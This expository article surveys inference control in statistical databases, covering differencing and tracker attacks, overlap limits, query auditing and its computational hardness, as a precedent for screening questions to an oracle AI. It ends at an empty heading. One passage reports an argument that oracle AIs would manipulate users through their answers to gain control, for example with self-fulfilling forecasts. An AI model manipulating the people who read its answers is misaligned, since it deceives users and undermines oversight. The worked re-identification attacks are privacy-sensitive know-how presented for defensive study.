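# Query auditing and inference control in statistical databases as a precedent for restricting questions to an oracle AI

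## Statistical databases, oracle AI and the problem of answers that combine

A statistical database holds confidential records and answers questions about groups of people, such as how many have a certain disease or what they earn in total, while its operator keeps individual records hidden. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989), a survey of the early research, describes two typical cases. A census office runs a database only to supply statistics. A hospital runs one for several kinds of user. Physicians may open a patient's whole file, but medical researchers may see only counts and averages computed from the same files.

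Such databases exist because their statistics are useful. *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, 2011) mentions dividing up public resources, evaluating medical treatments and understanding how disease spreads. Census offices also have a duty to publish. The United Nations principles of official statistics, which Statistics Austria sets out on its website, oblige agencies to compile figures of practical use and make them available impartially. Counts alone can reveal a great deal. *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage* (Samayamuthu, Kravchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied severe bleeding after childbirth through ENACT, a network that lets researchers query the records of 57 American medical institutions and returns only numbers of patients. Eight sites answered every query, and their counts covered 705,120 women who gave birth in hospital between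 2005 and 2022. The researchers calculated from these counts that about 8% had suffered such bleeding and that the yearly rate had risen from 4.0% to 6.8%. The network's software deliberately blurs its counts to protect patients.

The records must be kept confidential because of how they were gathered. The law compels people to provide census and tax data and in return protects it; others volunteer medical data, as Dwork notes, on a promise of confidentiality. Withholding individual files is not enough to keep the data confidential. Adam and Wortmann repeat a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois, split into more than two dozen categories and then by specialty and area. The breakdown was so fine that a reader could identify individual doctors.

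In 1963 the office chose which table to publish, as statistical agencies did for decades, and staff could modify each table before release. *Confidentiality and differential privacy in the dissemination of frequency tables* (Rinott, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2018) describes how user demand led agencies to add online servers, such as the US Census Bureau's FactFinder and the Australian TableBuilder, where people build their own tables. Users now choose the questions and their order, and can base each question on the previous answer. The Australian Bureau of Statistics warned in a June 2005 paper that any system offering such flexibility must protect against "table differencing".

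### Two counts and one diagnosis

Differencing requires only subtraction. In his lecture notes *Reconstruction Attacks*, Wu (2021) imagines an employee who has just joined a company and its health insurance plan. The employer may ask the insurer for statistics about the workforce. In a crude attack, the employer asks how many employees share the new recruit's birth date and postal district and have a certain stigmatizing condition. If the answer is 1, the new recruit probably has the condition. The insurer can block this attack by reporting every small count as "less than 5".

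So the employer instead asks how many employees who joined before the recruit's start date have the condition, and then how many who joined on or before that date have it. The answers are 417 and 418. If the recruit was the only person to start that day, the recruit has the condition. Had both answers been 417, the employer would have learned that the recruit does not have it. Either number would be harmless on its own, and neither is small enough to trigger the insurer's rule.

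In symbols, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if employee *i* has the condition and 0 if not. The first answer is the sum of *x*ᵢ over a group *G*. The second is the sum over *G* plus one more person, *p*. Subtract, and everything about *G* cancels:

(sum over *G* and *p*) − (sum over *G*) = *x*ₚ

The size of *G* cancels out, so a larger group gives no extra protection. Likewise, subtracting the payroll totals of two groups that differ by one employee gives that employee's salary to the cent.

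In Dwork's example of a differencing attack, someone asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. She adds that encrypting the data would not help, since the leak comes from the database working correctly. An eavesdropper on a coded message has no right to its contents, but the person who attacks a statistical database is usually a legitimate user who is entitled to accurate answers. An operator cannot keep that person out by turning away everyone who wants statistics. The attack has also been used on real data. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a course on data privacy, includes a differencing attack on the Israeli census that Ziv reported in 2013.

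A query's *query set* is the group of records it runs over; the employer's two query sets were *G* and *G* with the recruit added. A *compromise* occurs when a user can deduce a protected value from the answers. It is *full* if the user learns the value exactly, and *partial* if the user's beliefs about it shift too far. Adam and Wortmann illustrate both with a snooper who knows that a Mr. X is male, 42 years old and employed by a certain company. The snooper asks how many patients fit that description, gets the answer 1, and then asks how many patients fit it and have schizophrenia. An answer of 1 is a full compromise, while an answer of 0 is a partial one because it rules out schizophrenia without revealing the true diagnosis.

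For a number such as income, Adam and Wortmann count it as a partial compromise if the user can form an estimate whose variance (roughly, its expected squared error) falls below a threshold set by the database administrator. How accurately a user may estimate a confidential value is therefore a policy decision, and it has to be made before the mathematics can be applied.

The employer also knew, without querying the database, the recruit's start date and that nobody else started that day. Dwork calls this *auxiliary information*, meaning whatever an asker knows from other sources and can combine with the answers. She includes newspapers, labor statistics and prior belief. Her best-known case concerns a governor of Massachusetts whose medical records were in a supposedly anonymous insurance dataset. The dataset still listed each patient's birth date, sex and zip code, and linking it to the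 voter register identified his records. Adam and Wortmann observe that a defence works better the more it takes account of what each user already knows, but an operator can seldom find that out.

### Restricting, auditing and perturbing

*Inference control* is the general name for methods of stopping users from deducing protected facts from permitted answers. The methods fall into three families.

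**Restricting queries.** The operator decides in advance which questions are acceptable, for example by rejecting any query about fewer than five people. In TableBuilder, certain variables in a dataset cannot go into the same table, and a user who tries to combine them gets an error message, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Confidentiality and relative standard error* (2021). A reply that no answer will be given is called a *refusal* here, though the database papers mostly use "denial". The advantage of using restriction alone is that every answer the user does get is exact.

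**Auditing the history.** In *query auditing* the operator checks what a new answer would reveal in combination with earlier ones. An insurer with an auditor would give out the 417, recognize that the next answer could be subtracted from it, and refuse the question. If the employer had asked in the opposite order, the insurer would have given out the 418 and refused the question about the smaller group. Neither question is objectionable in itself, so no list of forbidden questions could have prevented the disclosure. Adam and Wortmann classify auditing as query restriction because, as with a fixed rule, the user gets either an exact answer or a refusal. But auditing takes far more work, since applying a fixed rule means checking one question, while an auditor has to consider everything the user has already heard. Monitoring usage is a looser form of auditing. When academics argued that an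 attacker could rebuild census data through TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019) called the claims "incorrect and alarmist", partly on the ground that the Bureau's staff watch patterns of usage for signs of an attack.

The operator can **perturb the answers**, introducing deliberate error instead of refusing to respond. It can add the error once to the stored records or separately to each answer. Suppose the insurer shifts every count at random by up to three. The employer might then see 419 and 416, a difference of minus three, which doesn't establish whether the recruit has the condition. The error would barely affect a researcher's estimate of how common the condition is.

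If perturbation adds a fresh error to each answer, a user can repeat the question and average the replies to estimate the true count. *Privacy Protection and Secondary Use of Health Data* (2021), a review of methods for medical records, concludes that systems which blur patient counts must detect and interrupt such repetition, and so must reliably identify their users. Marley and Leaver explain in *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables* that the Australian Bureau of Statistics' TableBuilder, which opened for census data in August 2009, instead draws its errors from a fixed look-up table, so a user who requests the same table twice gets the same numbers. However, the Bureau perturbs totals separately from the cells they sum, so columns do not always add up.

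Work on the hard question of how much error is enough led to differential privacy, which guarantees that the distribution of answers changes very little when any one person's record is added or removed.

Restriction gives accurate answers but rejects some queries, while perturbation answers every query approximately, according to InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*. Adam and Wortmann reviewed the available methods in 1989 and found none that prevented both full and partial compromise. Both approaches fit the arrangement described in Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, in which a mechanism between the researcher and the data may deny the query or alter the answer.

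### An AI that only answers questions

Some writers on AI safety have proposed putting a gatekeeper in much the same place, for different reasons. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, define an *oracle AI* as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were concerned about systems more intelligent than people, which would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might be flawed. Correcting the goals had proved harder than researchers expected, and removing every means of action except answering questions looked like a smaller problem. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

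Much of the remaining danger comes from the people who read the answers, since they can mix chemicals or move money and an oracle cannot. If answers are the only way the system affects the world, it makes sense to control which questions reach it and which answers leave it. The *question screen* is the person, rule or program that decides this.

The screen's criteria should depend on the danger it is meant to prevent. In an online discussion titled *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one commenter asked, half-jokingly, whether "safe" meant that humans could do nothing stupid with the answer or that the oracle would not consume the whole universe in working it out. The comment separates two dangers for a screen to consider, trouble that starts with people and trouble that starts with the machine.

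One risk is that an asker assembles harmful knowledge from separate answers, even if the oracle is accurate and has no harmful aims of its own. Somebody who wants to make a poison might ask about a solvent on Monday, storage temperatures on Wednesday and a purification step the week after. Each question could plausibly come from a chemistry student. The harm comes from combining the answers with each other and with what the asker already knew, so a screen that judges each question separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

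The other danger is that a single answer from an oracle can do harm by itself, even when the asker means well. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would be motivated to gain more control over the world by manipulating users through their answers, and that a highly intelligent one might be very successful at it. An answer changes what its reader does next, so a system with goals about the state of the world has a reason to choose answers for their effects. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail could start the run that makes it fail, and an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts would gain from issuing it.

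The database researchers worried about a dishonest user and assumed that the machine would compute what it was told to. Their problem is therefore most like the case of an asker who collects pieces of information from an oracle AI, and the parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

| Statistical database | Oracle AI |
|---|---|
| Database | Oracle |
| Protected record | Dangerous knowledge |
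| Auditor | Question screen |
| Refusal of a query | Refusal of a question |

A table like this does not prove that the match holds. Testing the match requires checking the database results one at a time, because each depends on exact assumptions about what is secret, what an answer reveals and what the asker already knows.

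## The 1970s: limits on query size and overlap, and how they failed

Many designers of statistical databases in the 1970s trusted the idea behind the insurer's refusal to report small counts in the differencing example. Under *query-set-size control*, the operator of a database with *n* records chooses a minimum *k* and answers a query only if its query set contains at least *k* records and at most *n* − *k*.

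Denning, Denning and Schwartz show in *The Tracker* (1979) why the rule needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Their example is an invented university college with twelve members. Salaries are confidential, but a user may ask for the number of people in any group and their total salary in thousands of dollars.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
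| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
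| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science. With no size limit, the user can ask for the total salary of female computer science professors, a group of one, and get 15. A lower limit blocks that query. But the user can still ask for the total salary of all twelve people, which is 194, and subtract the total for everybody except female computer science professors, which is 179, to get 15. The upper limit prevents this.

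With both limits in place, every answer combines the values of at least *k* people and leaves out at least *k* others. The check also takes very little computation, since it only requires counting the query set and comparing the count with two numbers.

### Trackers

Schlörer had already found a way round the rule for counts, and Palme had done the same for sums. Denning and colleagues call the method an *individual tracker*. If *k* is 2, the college database answers only for groups of two to ten people. The user splits the description of Dodd into "woman" and "professor of computer science", then asks for the total salary of all women (five people, 90) and of all women who are not professors of computer science (four people, 75). Both groups are large enough to get an answer, and the difference, 90 − 75 = 15, is Dodd's salary. The same subtraction on the counts, 5 − 4 = 1, confirms that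 only Dodd fits the description. If either group had been too small, the user could have added the same unrelated people to both, and they would have cancelled out in the subtraction.

This is differencing with a broad group chosen to satisfy the size rule. It is limited because the user needs a new tracker for every target and has to know enough to single the target out. A user who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science finds two such women, Dodd and Irons, and can learn that one of them earns 15 but not which one.

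Denning and colleagues removed the first limitation with the *general tracker*, a single group that unlocks every forbidden query in the database. Any group *T* will do if it contains at least 2*k* records and at most *n* − 2*k*. Write *q*(*C*) for the count or total that the user wants for some group *C* that is too small. Then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − [*q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*)]

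Together, the two padded groups on the right cover the records in *C* twice and every other record once. Subtracting the total for the whole database, which is in the square brackets, leaves only the records in *C*, each counted once.

The database answers all four queries because *T* has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records, and so does the rest of the database. *C* has fewer than *k* members, so adding them to either part gives a group that still has fewer than *n* − *k* records. If the forbidden group is too large rather than too small, the user applies the formula to the people outside it and subtracts the result from the database total.

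In the college, with *k* = 2, a general tracker needs four to eight members. There are seven men, so "male" qualifies.

| Permitted query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | 104 |
| Everyone else | 5 | 90 |
| Men, or female computer science professors | 8 | 119 |
| Everyone else, or female computer science professors | 5 | 90 |

The first two rows add up to the whole database, which has 12 people with salaries totaling 194. The formula gives a count of 8 + 5 − 12 = 1 and a salary of 119 + 90 − 194 = 15. The four answers together give one person's salary, even though each group has at least five members. To find another person's salary, the user keeps the first two answers and replaces only the last two.

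An operator might respond by raising *k*. A general tracker can exist only if *k* is at most a quarter of *n*, so in the college a minimum of four would rule it out, but users could then query only groups of four to eight people. Denning and colleagues describe a *double tracker*, which uses two groups, one inside the other, and can work for *k* up to a third of *n*. The college's four mathematicians and its eight professors, who include them, form such a pair. Dodd's salary can then be found by subtraction. The mathematicians earn 83 in total, and together with the female computer science professors they earn 98, so Dodd earns 15. Individual trackers usually exist even when *k* is close to half of *n* and hardly any query gets an answer.

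Trackers are easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if the database has at least 4*k* records in at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes, where *k* is the minimum query size. If the minimum is five, eleven different ages among twenty or more people are enough. Schlörer had calculated that when all the values in a category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. In a database of people, "male" is often a tracker.

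Individual trackers take more searching to find. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients, and a user who knew ten facts about a patient would have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide up those facts. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had definitively studied trackers in real databases. They also find it ironic that the more varied the people in a database are, the more useful its statistics are and the more likely it is to have a tracker. Ten years later, Adam and Wortmann found general agreement in the literature that getting round the size rule was "straight forward and cheap".

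### Limiting the overlap between queries

The queries in a tracker attack have most of their records in common, so a natural defense is to limit how many records two queries may share. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied this rule in *Secure Databases* (1979). DeMillo, Dobkin and Lipton had published a related result the year before, and Reiss's *Security in databases* (1979) treated database security as a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

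Dobkin and colleagues begin with a database of gifts from nine political donors. Users cannot choose their own groups and may see only twelve totals, each the sum of the gifts from three donors who share an industry, a party, a region or a degree of favour with the administration. Users can still work out every gift from these totals, including the first donor's $60,000, so fixing the groups in advance does not guarantee that individual gifts stay secret.

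They then consider a general rule under which every query asks for the sum over a group of *k* records, and no two groups may share more than *r* records. They ask how many queries a user who already knows *l* of the values needs to find one more value exactly.

An attack can succeed even when any two groups share at most one person. Suppose *k* = 3, *r* = 1, and seven people have unknown salaries *a* to *g*. The first six salaries form a grid, with *a*, *b*, *c* in the top row and *d*, *e*, *f* below. The user asks for the two row totals, *a* + *b* + *c* and *d* + *e* + *f*, and then for each column total with *g* added: *a* + *d* + *g*, *b* + *e* + *g* and *c* + *f* + *g*. Adding the three column answers and subtracting the two row answers leaves 3*g*, so these five permitted questions reveal *g*.

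The same construction works at any size. For *k* = 100, *r* = 1 and *l* = 0, the grid has 99 rows of 100 people, and the target is added to each of the 100 columns. This takes 99 + 100 = 199 queries on a database of at least 9,901 records.

No shorter attack exists. To isolate one salary, the user must add some answers and subtract others so that everybody else cancels. At least one query must leave out the target, because queries that all included the target could share nobody else, and nothing would cancel. Suppose the user subtracts the answer to that query. Each of its 100 members must cancel against an added answer, and no added query can contain two of them, because two queries can share only one person. The user therefore adds at least 100 answers. Each added query has at least 99 members besides the target, and by the same reasoning, cancelling them takes at least 99 subtracted answers,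 for a total of at least 199 queries.

Dobkin and colleagues printed a weaker theorem, which puts the minimum at 1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*, or 100 in this case. The bound usually credited to them and Reiss is (2*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*, which gives the correct 199. Neither bound covers partial compromise, but an operator who enforced the overlap limit and closed the database after 198 answers would be safe from exact disclosure if the user knew none of the salaries at the start. The minimum would drop from 199 to 149 queries if the user already knew 50 of the salaries, or to 20 if two groups could share ten records instead of one.

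Unlike the size rule, the overlap rule comes with a proof, but it forces the database to refuse many queries. Two groups that share at most one person cannot both contain the same pair of people, so once the database answers a query about one group, it cannot answer a query about a different group that contains any of the same pairs. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, and a database of 1,000 records contains 499,500. The database can therefore answer at most 100 such queries before the rule forbids every other group of that size, whichever groups the users choose. Dobkin and colleagues proved that with these settings nobody can compromise a database of fewer than 5,050 records.

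Ordinary questions use up the permitted queries much faster. Suppose the 1,000 records describe 500 women and 500 men, and the first user asks for the total salary of each sex. Any further group of 100 people must include at least 50 women or at least 50 men, so it shares far more than one record with an earlier query, and the database must refuse every new query after those two answers.

Adam and Wortmann also raise practical objections. An operator cannot release figures for both a group and part of it, such as all patients and the patients who had a certain treatment, though medical researchers constantly need both. The operator must keep a history of each user's queries and compare every new query with all the old ones. Several users can still divide the attack between them, so that no single history breaks the rule. Counting everybody's queries together would stop this, but all present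 and future users would then have to share 198 answers.

### Databases that lie and databases that sample

Medians can leak individual values, as sums can. Dobkin and colleagues examined a database that returns the middle value of a group of *k* people but does not reveal whose it is. The user takes *k* + 1 people and asks for the median *k* + 1 times, leaving out a different person each time. There are only two possible answers, the lower if the person left out is from the upper half and the higher if they are from the lower half, so the user learns who belongs to which half. With one extra person, the user can then make up a group with slightly more people from one half than the other, and again leave out its members in turn. The median stays the same until the user leaves out the person it belongs to. The attack takes at most 3(*k* + 1)/2 + 2 queries, or 152 for groups of 99.

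The database in that attack answers truthfully. In *Even Data Bases That Lie Can Be Compromised* (1978), DeMillo and colleagues showed that a series of questions could also expose a database that gave false answers. Their result cannot apply to every kind of lie, because a database whose answers had nothing to do with its records would reveal nothing, though it would also be useless. But false answers that still depend on the records can reveal them. Suppose no two people earn the same salary, and a database asked for the median salary of a group may return any salary in the group. If two groups have only one member in common and both answers are $21,450, that member must earn $21,450, whether or not either answer was the true median.

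Deliberate error protects records, then, only if the user cannot infer the true values despite it. Dorothy Denning's *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) was a detailed attempt to provide such protection. The known attacks all relied on the user controlling exactly which records went into each query. The US Census Bureau had long removed that control by publishing samples. Its public tape of the 1960 census contained one record in a thousand, so a snooper had at best a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a record to the right person. Samples that small are useless for a hospital database of a few thousand patients whose records change daily.

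Denning proposed answering each query from a large sample of its query set. The computer finds the matching records, keeps each one with a fixed probability *p*, and calculates a percentage or an average from those it keeps. In Denning's tests, *p* ranged from one half to fifteen sixteenths. The selection looks random but depends on the record and the wording of the query, so a user who repeats a question word for word gets the same answer, as with TableBuilder.

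For a percentage based on *m* matching records, the typical relative error is √((1 − *p*)/(*pm*)). At *p* = ½, a group of 100 gives an error of about 10%. At *p* = 15/16, a group of 667 gives an error of about 1%, which many researchers could accept.

Sampling errors distort the result of a tracker far more. A tracker obtains one person's value by subtracting the totals of large groups, and an error that is trivial for a group of hundreds can be several times larger than that value. Denning ran fifty random tracker attacks on each of three simulated databases, with 100, 500 and 1,000 records and *p* = 15/16. The attacker's estimates of the target's value were wrong by an average of 442%, 589% and 569%, respectively.

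Small groups were still vulnerable because, when *p* is high, the sample from a group of one usually contains that one record. Denning therefore recommended keeping a minimum group size as well. A user could also reword a question several times and average the replies, which gradually removes the sampling error. "Men aged 50 or over" and "men who are not under 50" describe the same people but produce different samples. Adding an empty category, such as pregnant men, also changes the sample without changing the group.

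Denning calculated that estimating a percentage for a group of 100 to within one record, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 versions of the question at *p* = 15/16 and about 1,500 at *p* = ½. Estimating one person's salary with a tracker takes far more. In a database of 20,000 records, with a tracker covering half of them, it takes over 85,300 estimates even at *p* = 15/16, assuming, as Denning did, that the values are evenly spread.

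Somebody typing questions by hand could not ask that many, but Denning conceded that a computer might. If the sample depended on the records found instead of the wording, rephrasing would no longer help. The user could still divide women into those under 20 and those 20 or over, then into pregnant and not pregnant, and add up each pair of answers to get new estimates of the same total. Denning could suggest only that the operator watch for suspicious sequences of queries. The scheme increased the number of queries needed for disclosure but did not prevent it, and theorists did not work out the general relation between the amount of error and the number of answers until the 2000s.

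Denning and colleagues had concluded in *The Tracker* that no system can offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics for any group a user chooses. Sampling gives up exactness, so an operator who wants exact answers has to refuse some queries instead. The size and overlap rules are poor ways to choose which ones. The size rule applies to each query separately, so it can't detect two permitted queries whose groups differ by one person. The overlap rule compares a query with earlier ones, but only by the number of records it shares with each.

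In the college, the group of all women and the group of women who are not computer science professors share four members, and subtracting the second group's salary total from the first's reveals Dodd's salary. The group of all women and the group of all professors also share four members, but no one can work out any individual's salary from those two totals. An overlap limit of four permits both pairs of queries, and a limit of three forbids both. To forbid only the first pair, the operator has to work out what can be inferred from the answers.

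## 1982 to 2005: checking the whole query history, and why it is computationally hard

At first, staff audited databases by reading logs of past queries to look for dangerous combinations. *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) replaced this manual review with an algebraic method, the *audit expert*, which determines exactly which individual values follow from a set of answered sums. It performs *online auditing*, deciding whether to answer each query as it arrives. *Offline auditing* checks a list of queries that have already been answered, so it can detect a compromise but not prevent one.

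Each answered sum gives the user an equation. Suppose three employees earn *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ thousand dollars. A user asks what the first two earn together and gets 90, then asks the same about the second and third and gets 110. The audit expert stores each query as a row with one column per employee, with a 1 for each employee in the query set and a 0 for the rest.

| Query | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Answer |
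|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Second and third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 110 |

The user can multiply these rows by any number and add or subtract them, and each result is another true equation. If some combination leaves a single non-zero entry, the user knows that person's salary. Here, subtracting the second row from the first gives *x*₁ − *x*₃ = −20. The user learns that the third employee earns 20 more than the first, but can't work out anyone's salary. The salaries could be 40, 50 and 60, or 60, 30 and 80.

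Now the user asks for the combined salary of the first and third employees. The true answer, *x*₁ + *x*₃ = 100, would reveal all three salaries. Subtracting *x*₁ − *x*₃ = −20 from it leaves 2*x*₃ = 120, so the salaries are 40, 50 and 60. The audit expert therefore refuses this third query, although it would have been harmless if asked first.

To check whether the answers expose anybody, the auditor simplifies the rows using the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, until each has a leading 1 in a column where all the others have 0. It then looks for a row with only one non-zero entry, which would expose somebody. It does not have to try every combination of rows, because any combination of the simplified rows has a non-zero entry in the leading column of every row it uses, so a combination with only one non-zero entry can use only one row.

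In the college database, this test distinguishes the two pairs of queries that no overlap limit could tell apart. Subtracting the row for women who are not computer science professors from the row for all women leaves one non-zero entry, Dodd's. No combination of the rows for all women and all professors isolates anybody. The test depends only on who belongs to each group, so the auditor would make the same decision whatever the salaries were.

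### The cost of an exact history

The stored history stays small however many questions users ask. A query whose answer follows from earlier answers simplifies to a row of zeros, so the auditor can answer it without storing a new row. For a database of *n* records, the auditor stores at most *n* − 1 rows, because *n* independent equations would reveal every value.

Checking each new query takes time proportional to *n*² at most, since the auditor may have to compare a row of *n* entries with nearly *n* stored rows. At a million steps a second, that means roughly a million steps, or one second, for 1,000 records and a trillion steps, or more than eleven days, for a million records. Chin and Ozsoyoglu recommended the method for small databases, and Adam and Wortmann agreed in 1989 that it suited only those.

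Checking takes much less computation if users may ask only for totals over consecutive records in some fixed order, such as everyone aged 30 to 40. Each answer is the difference between two running totals, one just before the first record in the range and one just after the last. A person's value leaks when a chain of these differences links the running totals on either side of that person's record. Adam and Wortmann report a 1984 result by Chin and others that this check takes time proportional to *n*, as long as users have asked fewer than *n* queries.

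A different way to save effort is to look for signs of an attack instead of calculating what the answers imply. McLeish proposed this in 1983 for databases that code each record as a string of bits. In Adam and Wortmann's hospital example, 17 bits encode the clinic, sex, age and disease. A query fixes some of the bits and leaves the others open. McLeish argued that attackers would tend to ask queries that conveyed little information by a certain measure. For 17 bits, the measure is lowest on average when a query leaves about 84% of them open, so an operator could watch for users whose queries kept leaving about that share open. Adam and Wortmann considered the study preliminary.

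The audit expert prevents full compromise but not partial compromise. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with the sales of three car models. Models A and C together sold 200, and models A and B together sold 4,200. These totals can't be solved for any single model's sales, so the audit expert would release both. But sales cannot be negative, so model A sold at most 200 and model B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. A user therefore learns model B's sales to within 5%.

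To catch such leaks, the auditor must calculate the smallest and largest value that each record could have. Li and colleagues showed that, if the values may be fractions, this takes two linear programs per record. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear limits. They put the total time for *m* queries on *n* records at the order of *mn*⁵·⁵, compared with *mn*² for the audit expert. With 1,000 records, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 30 billion times as much work. A follow-up, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, still described existing methods as requiring excessive computation for arbitrary queries. If the values must be whole numbers, Li and colleagues showed that the problem belongs to a class that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general.

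Auxiliary information can also defeat the audit. If a user of the salary database already knows that the first employee earns 40, the two permitted answers reveal the other salaries, unless the administrator has entered that fact as an extra row. Adam and Wortmann mention the opposite error, in which the audit expert refuses some queries that the actual user could not have exploited. It does so because it was designed for users who know exactly who is in every query set, and Denning had pointed out in 1983 that few users of real databases would.

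Users who pool their answers can defeat an auditor that keeps a separate history for each user, just as they can defeat the overlap rule. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing could work in practice because operators had no feasible way to account for such collusion.

If the auditor kept a single history for everybody, all users would share at most *n* − 1 independent answers for as long as the records stayed the same. With a database of 1,000 people, the auditor could give 999 such answers and would then have to refuse every question whose answer did not follow from those already given. This allows far more answers than the overlap rule, which stopped after two ordinary questions in the earlier example, but early users could still use them all up.

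Early users' choice of questions can also reduce how many answers the auditor can safely give. Suppose researchers want six totals from the college: the salaries of all five women, and the five totals that each leave out one woman. If the auditor answers the first question, it must refuse the other five, because subtracting any of those totals from the first would reveal a salary. If it refuses the first question, it can safely answer any four of the others. With 100 women and the same kinds of totals, the auditor can give only one answer if it answers the first question, but 99 if it refuses it.

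Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that choosing which queries to answer to give users the most information without a compromise is NP-complete. No known efficient method always finds the best choice, although checking a proposed choice is quick. An online auditor must also decide whether to answer each query before later queries arrive.

Adam and Wortmann concluded that auditing was impractical except on a dedicated, centralized system with few users and one confidential attribute. Even so, they thought it "too early to eliminate auditing completely from consideration".

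### When every record is yes or no

The audit expert assumes that a value can be any number. Many confidential facts, such as whether a patient has a disease, can only be yes or no. Lecture slides by Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, show how much difference this makes with four patients whose records are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1

*y* + *z* = 1

*x* + *z* = 1

If fractions and negative numbers were possible, these equations would have infinitely many solutions. The user could choose any value for *z*, then set *x* and *y* to 1 − *z* and *w* to 2*z* − 1. No row operation isolates a patient's value, so the audit expert would permit all three queries. But if every value is 0 or 1, *z* cannot be 0, because *w* would be −1. So *z* and *w* are 1 and *x* and *y* are 0, which means the three answers reveal all four diagnoses.

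A single count can also expose people. If a query counts how many of two patients have a disease and the answer is 2, both have it. Shmatikov points out that any count query would be unsafe for some possible set of records, so an auditor that refused all such queries would answer nothing. It has to consult the actual records when deciding, so a refusal could itself reveal information about them.

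In *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000; journal version 2003) studied how hard it is to check for compromises of this kind when the attribute is Boolean, meaning it has only two possible values. They proved that deciding whether a list of sums determines at least one person's value is *coNP-hard*.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP contains the problems in which short evidence can prove that the answer is yes, as a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. coNP contains the problems in which short evidence can prove that the answer is no.

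An auditor may need to decide whether the answers determine a certain patient's bit. If they don't, two sets of records that both fit every answer but differ on that patient are enough to prove it. If they do, nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short. The obvious method is to rule out every alternative, but 300 patients with one bit each have 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of records, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

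A problem is coNP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in coNP. Such a method would also yield one for every problem in NP, because swapping yes and no answers turns one class into the other. P would then equal NP, which most theorists doubt. Boolean auditing is *coNP-complete*, which means that it is coNP-hard and also belongs to coNP.

### From a puzzle to an audit

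One way to prove that auditing is this hard is to rewrite a known hard problem as an audit. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) give a short proof of this kind in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, using a problem called 1-in-3-SAT. Given a list of triples of people, the task is to decide whether some set of people includes exactly one person from each triple. Schaefer had shown that this problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP.

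Jonsson and Krokhin turn each triple into a count query with the answer 1 and add a patient whom no query mentions. If the puzzle has a solution, some set of records fits the answers, and the extra patient's bit could be either 0 or 1. If the puzzle has no solution, no set of records fits. The extra patient then counts as exposed under the formal definition of auditing, because there are no two fitting sets of records that differ on that patient's bit. An auditor that always gave the right verdict would therefore also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

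The proof can be adapted to meet the objection that a real database never gives contradictory answers. In the adapted version, each query covers the extra patient, *u*, and one triple, and only *u* has the disease, so the truthful answer to every query is 1. If *u* were healthy, each triple would have to contain exactly one patient with the disease, and finding a set of patients that fits is the original puzzle. The answers therefore reveal that *u* has the disease exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

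With four other patients, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the user can ask about *u* together with each of the four possible triples:

*u* + *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*u* + *a* + *b* + *d* = 1

*u* + *a* + *c* + *d* = 1

*u* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1

If *u* is healthy, each of the four triples contains one case, so their counts add up to four. But each patient in the triples belongs to three of them, so the sum must be a multiple of three. Four is not, so *u* must have the disease. The audit expert would not detect this, because giving everybody the value one quarter also satisfies the equations. Without the last query, *u* is no longer exposed, since *a* could be the one with the disease, but the answers still reveal that *b*, *c* and *d* are healthy.

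Anyone can work out this small case by hand. With thousands of overlapping triples, there may be no simple count that settles the question, and every known general method can end up searching an enormous number of possibilities.

### Two ways around the difficulty

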